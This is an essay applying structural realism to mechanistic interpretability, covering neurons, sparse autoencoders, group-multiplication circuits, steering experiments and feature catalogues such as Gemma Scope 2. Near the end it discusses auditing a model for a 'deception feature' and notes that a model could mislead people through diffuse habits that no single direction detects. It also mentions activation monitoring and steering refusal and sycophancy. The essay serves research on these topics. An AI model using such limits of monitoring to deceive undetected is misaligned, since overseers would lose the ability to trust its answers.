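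Identifier vectors may be the nearest thing to a feature that consists only of relations. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss them, drawing on experiments by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt. To keep track of which facts go together, a model may attach similar vectors to the related tokens. In "Ann lives in Rome and Bob lives in Oslo", Ann and Rome would share one identifier, and Bob and Oslo another. Any two sufficiently different vectors would work, and swapping them between the pairs would not change who lives where. A dictionary might find nothing to label, because the vectors could be effectively random from one text to the next. But the matching relation still holds between tokens, so this example too fits the moderate ontic view better than the eliminative one.

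## What survives a change of interpretability method

Worrall trusted Fresnel's equations because they survived the rejection of the ether. Structure can also survive in a theory without equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chemists once held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's oxygen theory rejected phlogiston but kept the classification of burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (heating them until they crumble to powder) as a single kind of process, with the smelting of ore as its reverse.

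Interpretability researchers have changed their methods several times, and most changes brought a new candidate for the basic parts of a network. If the relations between activations survived these changes while the proposed parts were replaced, structuralists would have an argument like Worrall's.

### From neurons to text, and back to neurons

| Method | What it takes as its unit |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | One hidden unit, and so one native axis |
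| Probes and steering vectors | A direction, usually found with labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | A dictionary entry that helps rebuild a layer's activations |
| Transcoders | A dictionary entry that helps predict a block's output from its input |
| Decomposition of weights | A part of the weights that performs one operation |
| Translation into text | Nothing smaller than an activation vector, which a second model describes in words |

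The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey describes this history in Thomas Kuhn's terms. Kuhn thought that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until results it cannot explain pile up and cause a crisis. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey argues that the field has had one paradigm with two waves. The first wave studied neurons and ran into trouble when many of them turned out to be polysemantic. The second relied on superposition and sparse autoencoders, and Sharkey thinks it has reached a crisis too. He suggests that a third wave may be about to begin.

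Some leading teams have since changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now favours safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was working well enough to support monitoring, though not to serve as the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

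These decisions are weaker evidence against features than the history of physics is against the ether. The pessimistic induction starts from theories that scientists came to think were false, but Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and the team has to investigate cases of misbehaviour. A laboratory can stop listing features because the work takes too long, even if the features exist.

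Interpretability researchers have returned to neurons, whereas physicists have not returned to the ether. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons why researchers had left neurons: many were polysemantic, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feedforward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, an image classifier seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

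The case for neurons has limits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to stay within the same rise in loss. Within each of four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

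Researchers used to label a neuron mainly by the inputs that activate it. Now Tigges and colleagues trace what drives it and what later parts of the network do with its output, while Shone and Dunlap look at what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though the inputs have little in common. A structuralist can point out that researchers now identify the neuron by its relations to the rest of the network. A feature realist can answer that it was a real unit all along and that the field gave up on it too soon. On either view, the unit researchers have returned to is a native axis, which the Gram matrix omits.

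### What a fair test requires

To show that a structure survived a change of method, a structuralist should name the structure before trying the new method. The new method should not rely on the old method's units, and it must be possible for the structure not to appear in the new results.

Most changes in the table fail the last condition. Rival dictionaries share approximately the same geometry because they all have to reconstruct the same activations. A dictionary that reconstructs every vector to within a distance ε cannot change the distance between any two by more than 2ε. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 2.83 apart. If a dictionary reconstructs each to within 0.1, the reconstructed vectors are between 2.63 and 3.03 apart, whatever its entries stand for. The same is true of a transcoder that accurately predicts a block's output vectors.

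Translation into text does not have this guarantee, but it raises another problem. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the describing model may report thoughts that the activation does not encode. If two inputs with similar activations receive similar descriptions, the similarity might come from the activations or from the phrasing the describing model tends to produce.

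Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help with both kinds of method. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If two methods agree as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, their agreement is not evidence of anything the network has learned.

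Methods that start from the weights are a better test. In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), Sharkey discusses a method that splits a network's weights into components meant to correspond to separate mechanisms. The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. None of these requirements involves reconstructing activations. A structuralist could predict that inputs with similar activation vectors will need similar sets of components, and the prediction could fail. Two inputs might have activation vectors that are far apart along a direction the later weights ignore, and so need the same components.

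The Jacobian lens also depends on more than the activations. It uses derivatives, which measure how a small change at one layer would affect what comes later, and averages them into one linear map per layer. Two networks with identical activations at a given layer but different later weights would generally give different readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that first groups the activations and in practice discards the groups that give poor readings. Discarding them probably removes noise, but it also partly selects for readings that make sense to people.

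Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers of the network and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier researchers had concluded that representations change from layer to layer, a structural claim about how the layers relate. If the new result holds, the intervention has overturned that claim while restoring the neuron as a unit of analysis. The reverse happened to Fresnel's theory, whose equations survived when physicists abandoned the ether.

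### Three explanations of one task

Researchers have explained the same small networks three times, which makes it easier to see what lasted. The networks learn to multiply the elements of a finite group. The main example is S₅, the group of all 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It receives two permutations, x and y, and has to name the one equivalent to applying y and then x.

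Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks using group representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. Hours on a clock face are a simple example, with a rotation of 30 degrees for each hour. To add 9 and 5, we multiply their two rotation matrices. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

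2 cos(30° × (9 + 5 − c)),

which is 2 for the correct answer, 2 o'clock, and 1.73 for 1 and 3 o'clock.

On this account, the network stores the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them using its ReLU units, and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹), which is greatest when z is the product xy. S₅ has six irreducible representations (ones that do not split into smaller ones), not counting the trivial one that sends everything to 1. The main network used two of the six. The scores predicted from these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output, and using them alone reduced its test loss by 70%. Networks with other random seeds used other representations.

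Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons respond to cosets, and found no sign that the networks store or multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, whose "matrices" are just the numbers 1 and −1. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group. For example, sorting the permutations of five objects by where they move the fifth object gives five cosets.

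Stander and colleagues give an example of such a neuron. It receives a number from each permutation and adds them:

| Position p | Number from y, if y moves the object in position 5 to p | Number from x, if x moves the object in position p to position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when both permutations involve the same p, so the combined permutation moves the object from position 5 to position 1. If y moves it to position 4 but x takes its object from position 2, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron is active, so the object does not end up in position 1. When the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so other neurons with different numbers must cover those cases. Repeating this for all 25 pairs of positions identifies the permutation.

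More than 99% of neurons in 228 trained networks concentrated on cosets to some degree, most of them very strongly. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of a negative sum. As the coset account predicts, the networks still got every answer right, and their average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the two accounts. They found that a neuron receives

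bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′

from the two inputs. The vector a is the same for a whole group of neurons, while b and b′ come from a small set of vectors that the matrices merely shuffle among themselves. In the four-dimensional representation that these networks most often learn, the set has five evenly spaced vectors. Since ρ(x) can only send b to one of five places, the first term takes at most five values, one for each coset. This explains the cosets. It also explains why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, which being constant on cosets does not guarantee.

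In the first paper, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, and the combined account explains why. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. The smallest set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

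### What the later explanations kept

| Claim | Stander and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks concentrate on a few irreducible representations | Kept, as a result of cosets | Kept, as a separate fact |
| Networks store whole matrices and multiply them | Dropped, except for the sign | Replaced by sums over a shuffled set of vectors |
| Neurons are constant on cosets | Added | Kept, with a new explanation |

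This resembles Worrall's pattern, because two mathematical regularities survived when the account of the mechanism changed. The regularities were also more widespread than the final mechanism, since Wu and colleagues found both in every network they examined but claim to understand only about half of those networks.

Wu and colleagues tested their understanding by turning each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every pair of inputs. For 100 networks trained on S₅, their own explanation guaranteed close to 100% for about half and nothing for most of the rest, while the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. They do not count this as strong evidence against cosets, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. They are also wary of treating interventions as positive evidence, because when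 they repeated those of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the results went in the same direction as the original ones.

The case is difficult for a structuralist because all three explanations kept the neurons and changed the account of what they compute, whereas the second condition of a fair test requires the later method to do without the earlier units. One of the surviving regularities also depends on the native axes, which are the individual neurons. If we rotate the numbers that one input contributes to the hidden layer, the layer as a whole still draws on the same few representations, and the Gram matrix of those numbers still shows which. But the rotation can destroy the coset pattern, because mixing a neuron that tracks where the fifth object goes with one that tracks the fourth produces a neuron that depends on both. The surviving regularities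 therefore include both similarity structure and a fact about individual neurons.

Only part of the structure could have been lost. Any function on a finite group is a sum of terms from the group's irreducible representations, so researchers can always describe a network in those terms. But this network used two of the six representations, when it could have used all of them.

Later theoretical work started from training rather than from the activations of trained networks. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses how training unfolds from very small starting weights. It describes a property of its construction for solving the task as essentially equivalent to the main claim of Wu and colleagues. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also uses representations to describe what training produces, although its training procedure learns the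 directions of the weights before their sizes, unlike ordinary training. Representations reappear when researchers start from training, which is better evidence than another good fit to the activations would be.

### Hindsight and a short record

Critics of structural realism can object that any two successive theories have something in common, which a structuralist will later call the structure. Research on modular addition illustrates this problem. The numbers 0 to 58 also form a group when each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 59, but because 59 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just zero, so there are no useful cosets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds "approximate cosets" instead. A neuron whose response repeats 15 times over the 59 numbers peaks about every 3.93 of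 them, so if it responds strongly to a, it also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4.

This description covers both "clock" and "pizza" networks, which differ in their low-level details, and it may well capture something they share. But a prediction of exact cosets would have been wrong, and the description counts as a success only because the definition was loosened afterwards. A structuralist can avoid this problem by fixing the definition and the permitted error in advance. That is unusually easy with groups, because mathematicians defined cosets and representations long before anyone trained a neural network.

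The existing mathematics may also have limited what researchers looked for. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) notes that the solution was already well known in the earlier studies. The paper itself studies an infinite group, where the network's solution suggested two results that do not follow immediately from the known algorithm. The researchers proved both without using the network. These results were not drawn from answers the researchers already knew, and they do not depend on the method that suggested them.

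The record is also very short, since the three explanations appeared within two years, and it covers only tiny networks on a task with an exact answer. If every method belongs to one paradigm, as in Sharkey's history, the record contains even less independent evidence, because what persists may be the field's assumptions. Fresnel and Maxwell disagreed about what light is, whereas a researcher who moves from autoencoders to transcoders still expects to find a sparse list of features.

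One reply draws on P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, who think philosophers should argue about particular theories instead of science as a whole. On this approach, the group-multiplication case can support belief in those representations without a general law that structure survives. Researchers can also repeat a change of method, which historians of physics cannot do. They could train a thousand networks, write down which relations they expect to last, and apply the old and new methods to each. That would show whether a result depends on the random seed, but a general argument like Worrall's requires a larger sample of independent methods, which training more networks would not provide.

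## What each view implies for a catalogue of features

According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer prioritizes basic research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, but in December 2025 it released a large collection of them for others to use. Lists of features are still available, and what someone may conclude from one depends on which view of features they hold.

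### What a catalogue contains

A feature catalogue is a dictionary with notes on each entry. Besides its direction d, an entry usually has a short label (often written by a language model), the texts on which it is most active, and a record of what happens when someone steers with it. Steering means adding a multiple of d to an activation vector a, giving a + αd, and letting the model continue from there.

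*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for five sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open language model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries at three places. At four layers of each model, the dictionaries for the residual stream come in four sizes, from about 16,000 entries to about a million, and at three levels of sparsity. One layer's residual stream can therefore have up to twelve dictionaries, with about four million entries in total. Google generally recommends the two middle sizes on one of the download pages, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*.

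Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lets visitors search the labels, open an entry by its number and try steering. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstrates safety-relevant features in the largest model. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes researchers will use the collection to audit AI agents and counter hallucinations, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

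Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page for general readers describes millions of features, each a detector for a specific concept. McDougall and colleagues are more careful, calling the catalogue's entries "latents" and keeping "features" for the concepts that the model may represent. The four positions disagree about how latents relate to features.

For a feature realist, an entry in a catalogue can be right or wrong, and the catalogue can omit a feature that exists. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) fits this view, since it applies a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. On the epistemic view, researchers choose the entries as a way of describing the network, and only the relations they describe are findings. On the moderate ontic view, an entry is a position in a structure, as being third in line to a throne is a position in a family. On the eliminative view,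 the catalogue is like a list of constellations, which helps people find their way around but cannot turn out to be missing one.

### The entry for Tuesday

Suppose an entry makes the six statements below, with angles from the idealised weekday circle.

| Statement | Feature realist | Epistemic | Moderate ontic | Eliminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d has these coordinates | Keep | Keep as notation | Keep as notation | Keep as notation |
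| It is most active on "Tuesday", "Tues." and "the day after Monday" | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Its cosine similarity is 0.62 with Monday's entry and −0.90 with Friday's | Keep | Keep if rival dictionaries agree | Keep | Restate as similarities between texts |
| Adding 5d makes the model more likely to write "Tuesday" | Keep | Keep as a further relation | Keep | Keep |
| This is the model's feature for Tuesday | Keep | Strike out as unknowable | Keep as the name of a position | Strike out as false |
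| The model has exactly seven weekday features | Keep | Strike out as unknowable | Keep if the structure has seven such positions | Strike out, as there is no such fact |

A feature realist would keep the entry as it is and treat every line as a claim that could be refuted. The label would be wrong if the feature also responded to any scheduled meeting, and the catalogue would be missing a feature if the model had a separate one for Shrove Tuesday.

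An epistemic structuralist might write, "Texts about Tuesday produce activation vectors more like those for Monday than those for Friday, and d is a convenient axis for recording this." The similarity table does not include the steering result, so the structuralist has to count that result as additional structure.

On the moderate ontic view, the entry would read, "Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday in a ring of seven, and texts that mention Tuesday occupy this position." The second clause is needed because the distances alone do not show which position is Tuesday's. An eliminativist would write only that adding 5d makes "Tuesday" more likely and that texts mentioning Tuesday have large inner products with d. The eliminativist would keep the label as an index term.

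All four views keep the steering result in the catalogue, but only a realist is likely to treat it as evidence for the claim on the line below, that this is the model's feature for Tuesday.

### Can you spray a feature?

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that we should believe in unobservable things when we can routinely use them to produce effects in something else. Discussing an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons and positrons onto a superconducting metal sphere, he concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real". This is nearly the opposite of Worrall's position, since Hacking believed in the entities and left open whether the theories about them were true. Researchers can push activations along a feature direction and change what a model writes, so by Hacking's criterion the direction seems to be real.

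Critics object that the criterion lets in too much, because a manipulation can seem to succeed when it has not. This is a serious worry in a network, since a researcher can add any vector, including a random one. A realist therefore needs the effect to be specific to d.

The effect of a push cannot be wholly particular to one direction. For a small push, the change in any one output is roughly linear in the vector added, so if d is the most effective direction, a push of the same length 20 degrees away has 94% of its effect, and one 45 degrees away has 71%. Directions far from d can also have the same effect with a longer push. In the earlier example, the next unit has weights 2 and −1, so adding (1, 0), which lies along the first native axis, raises its sum by 2. Adding (2, 2), which lies along the colleague's diagonal, also raises it by 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2.

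The same push can also be described in more than one way. One unit along the first native axis is 0.71 units along each of the colleague's two diagonals, so both researchers in the toy case can say the experiment manipulated their own features. Hacking's physicists did not face this problem, because they could not describe a beam of electrons as a mixture of two other particles. A realist can reply that the better description is the one on which a single feature changes and a single, intelligible effect follows, and researchers can test for this.

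### What steering experiments have found

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested in *AxBench* whether dictionary entries have the effects their labels suggest. They took 500 labels for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models and steered with the matching entries. A language model then graded the responses from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is low if any grade is low.

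| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Dictionary entry | 0.165 |

They also tried choosing, for each concept, the entry that best detected it in labelled examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score slipped to 0.157. The entry that best detects a concept need not be the one that makes a model write about it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a similar gap in a toy network whose true features are known. An entry's direction can match a feature geometrically even if the entry never activates when the feature is present.

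Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract properties. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up by relabelling entries with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each entry. On several forums, the entries steered about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. A realist can say that many directions were right but had the wrong labels. But because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, the result supports some entries and not the catalogue as a whole.

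Other experiments test whether a different direction would have worked as well. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, using average differences between contrasting answers. Across 109 settings, this shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on new questions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels, or random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the steering vectors did. Raj adds that this does not make the direction the unique representation of the behaviour. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to d, so beating random vectors is little evidence about directions close to d.

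The interventions also sometimes had unintended effects. In free writing, pushing either way along the hallucination direction increased hallucination. On average, the interventions cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by about ten points, although most individual drops were within the margin of error.

Comparing a direction with other meaningful directions is a stricter test than comparing it with random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for one task with directions for others, all at the same length. In a Llama model, the target direction had an effect of 0.82, while the others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target direction had an effect of 0.54, while three other structured directions had effects between 0.61 and 0.67 and a random one had 0.18. By this test, the direction is specific to the task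 in the Llama model but not in the Qwen model. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) also found a selective effect. A direction that discriminated between two user intentions steered the models' replies, but the direction between the two groups' average activations did not.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found, for each entry, the smallest push that made a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Entries with many close neighbours in the dictionary needed smaller pushes, with a correlation as strong as −0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and about −0.2 in Llama. Khan and colleagues suggest that the neighbours add to the effect. If two entries have a cosine similarity of 0.6, pushing 5 units along one also moves the activations 3 units along the other. If so, part of the effect that the catalogue records for one entry comes from its neighbours. They did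 not measure whether the neighbours contributed, or what else the pushes changed.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove that infinitely many different vectors steer equally well, as long as the linear approximation holds and later layers ignore some directions. In their experiments, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector barely changed the formality or politeness of the output. But they mainly compare two steered versions of a model, so they would also find no difference if neither vector had much effect. That may be why two sentiment vectors more than 120 degrees apart appeared equivalent.

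Together, the experiments suggest that a model often has a range of directions that produce an effect most other directions do not. This is enough to reject the idea that catalogue entries are arbitrary labels for directions that all have similar effects. It doesn't settle which direction within the range is the feature, and an eliminativist can accept every result as a fact about vectors and outputs. The angles between directions also don't predict the effects on their own. Raj found that the similarity between two behaviours' directions correlated only weakly (0.29) with how far steering one shifted the other.

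### Are the entries basic units?

A realist also needs the entries to be the right size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. Its experiments test completeness and atomicity, mostly on GPT-2.

To test whether the smaller dictionary was complete, the researchers moved entries into it from a larger one. Some entries made the reconstructions worse until the researchers removed similar entries from the smaller dictionary, so they carried information it already had. Others improved the reconstructions straight away, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Realists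 can accept this incompleteness because they expect short lists to leave things out.

The test of atomicity is more damaging. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Sparsity encourages such compounds. Suppose a dictionary has to describe objects that come in three colours and three shapes. With one entry for each colour and one for each shape, it needs six entries, two of which are active at a time. With one entry for each combination, it needs nine, but only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even though it represents nothing new.

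The pieces may not be atoms either. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its entries resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. A different size would presumably yield different pieces. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary's size to suit the task. An eliminativist would give the same advice, but on the grounds that nothing other than the task could make one size better than another.

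Lewis Smith's critique of the strong feature hypothesis concerns what even a perfect dictionary of features would leave out. The hypothesis assumes that everything a network represents has its own direction, and that people can understand the meaning of each of these directions in isolation. If both assumptions hold, a large enough catalogue describes the whole computation. Smith accepts that many features are directions but doubts both assumptions.

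He argues against the idea of a single simple meaning by pointing out that "dog" can count as one concept or as a compound of breeds, and that nothing in a network has to determine which is right. Some directions might also resemble the counter in a computer program's loop, which is needed for the program to run but stands for nothing in the input or output. He uses Daniel Dennett's notion of tacit representation to argue against the idea that every representation has a direction. A chess program may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program then contains its decision, but perhaps no variable for the reasons. A longer list would not help, since in the limit an autoencoder could give each activation vector its own entry.

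Smith's argument counts against the claim that a catalogue is complete, but a realist can give up that claim and still hold that some of the entries are real. The argument helps structuralists less than they might hope, because a similarity table for one layer would also miss whatever the network represents only in how it computes.

### "The model has no feature for deception"

An auditor might want to report that a model has no feature for deception. For a feature realist, this claim could be true. Failing to find such a feature in a dictionary is weak evidence for the claim, because dictionaries are known to miss some features and mislabel others. Finding a direction for deception can reveal a problem, but the lack of one would not show that the model is honest. On Smith's account, a model could mislead people through many small habits, none of which involves such a direction.

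On the epistemic view, the claim may be true, but nobody could know it. The auditor can still report a weaker claim, for example that no weighted sum of the activations separates deceptive answers from honest ones in new examples. The similarity structure determines what linear readouts can extract. The examples have to be new because some weighted sum will separate almost any two groups when a layer has more units than there are examples.

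On the moderate ontic view, the claim means that nothing in the structure occupies the position a deception feature would have. It can be true, but only once the auditor has specified that position. The auditor might require, for example, that the feature is active when the model asserts what it elsewhere treats as false, is close to the entries for secrecy and pretence, and changes the model's answer when used for steering. Two auditors who include different relations could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

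On the eliminative view, the claim that a model has no feature for deception is trivially true, because no model has features. It is true even of a model that deceives people constantly. An eliminativist therefore has to ask a question about behaviour instead, such as whether any pattern in the activations predicts deceptive answers.

The views also differ on whether there is a right number of features. *Gemma Scope 2* offers lists of four different lengths for one layer's residual stream, and a realist must say that at most one of these lengths is right, unless features exist at several levels. On the epistemic view, there may be a right number that we cannot learn. The Gram matrix does determine its own rank, which is the number of independent directions that the activation vectors span. In the toy case, the rank is two on either researcher's list. But a network that uses superposition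 has more features than independent directions, so a realist cannot use the rank to count features. An eliminativist can count the entries in a list without learning how many of anything the model contains.

### What to write down

The views also differ on what a catalogue should record. A feature realist has the most reason to report how often each entry recurs across random seeds, because recurrence is evidence that the feature is real. *Gemma Scope 2* provides extra seeds for only one combination of dictionary size and sparsity in each group, so its users can check recurrence for only some of its feature lists. An epistemic structuralist can use the same figures to decide where to stop listing individual directions and instead describe the region they share. An eliminativist needs the figures only if results from one dictionary have to carry over to another.

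On the moderate ontic view, a catalogue must include relations among its entries, while for a realist they are optional. The catalogue need not store the angles between entries, because anyone with the dictionary can calculate them. But researchers have to measure joint activity on text. In a small test by Bhalla and colleagues, grouping entries by joint activity put them in the right manifolds when grouping by angles did not. A dictionary of 16,384 entries has about 134 million pairs, so in practice a catalogue would keep only the strongest links.

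The last change is to list each manifold as a single entry. "Tuesday" would then be one value of "day of the week", and the entry would give the plane, the order of the days and the texts that determine which day is which. Realists who think every feature is a direction would object, but other realists could accept it, and so could defenders of the moderate ontic view.

It would also correct the line about steering. On the idealised circle, adding d to the vector for Friday gives a point between Wednesday and Thursday, less than half as far from the centre as a real day. Adding 5d gives a point within about six degrees of Tuesday, but more than four times as far from the centre as a real day. No single vector moves every day to Tuesday, since the steps from Monday and Wednesday point in largely opposite directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026)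 found that steering works less well when the differences between training examples point in conflicting directions like this. An entry for the whole circle could instead specify a rotation of the activations within the plane, by 51.4 degrees for each day.
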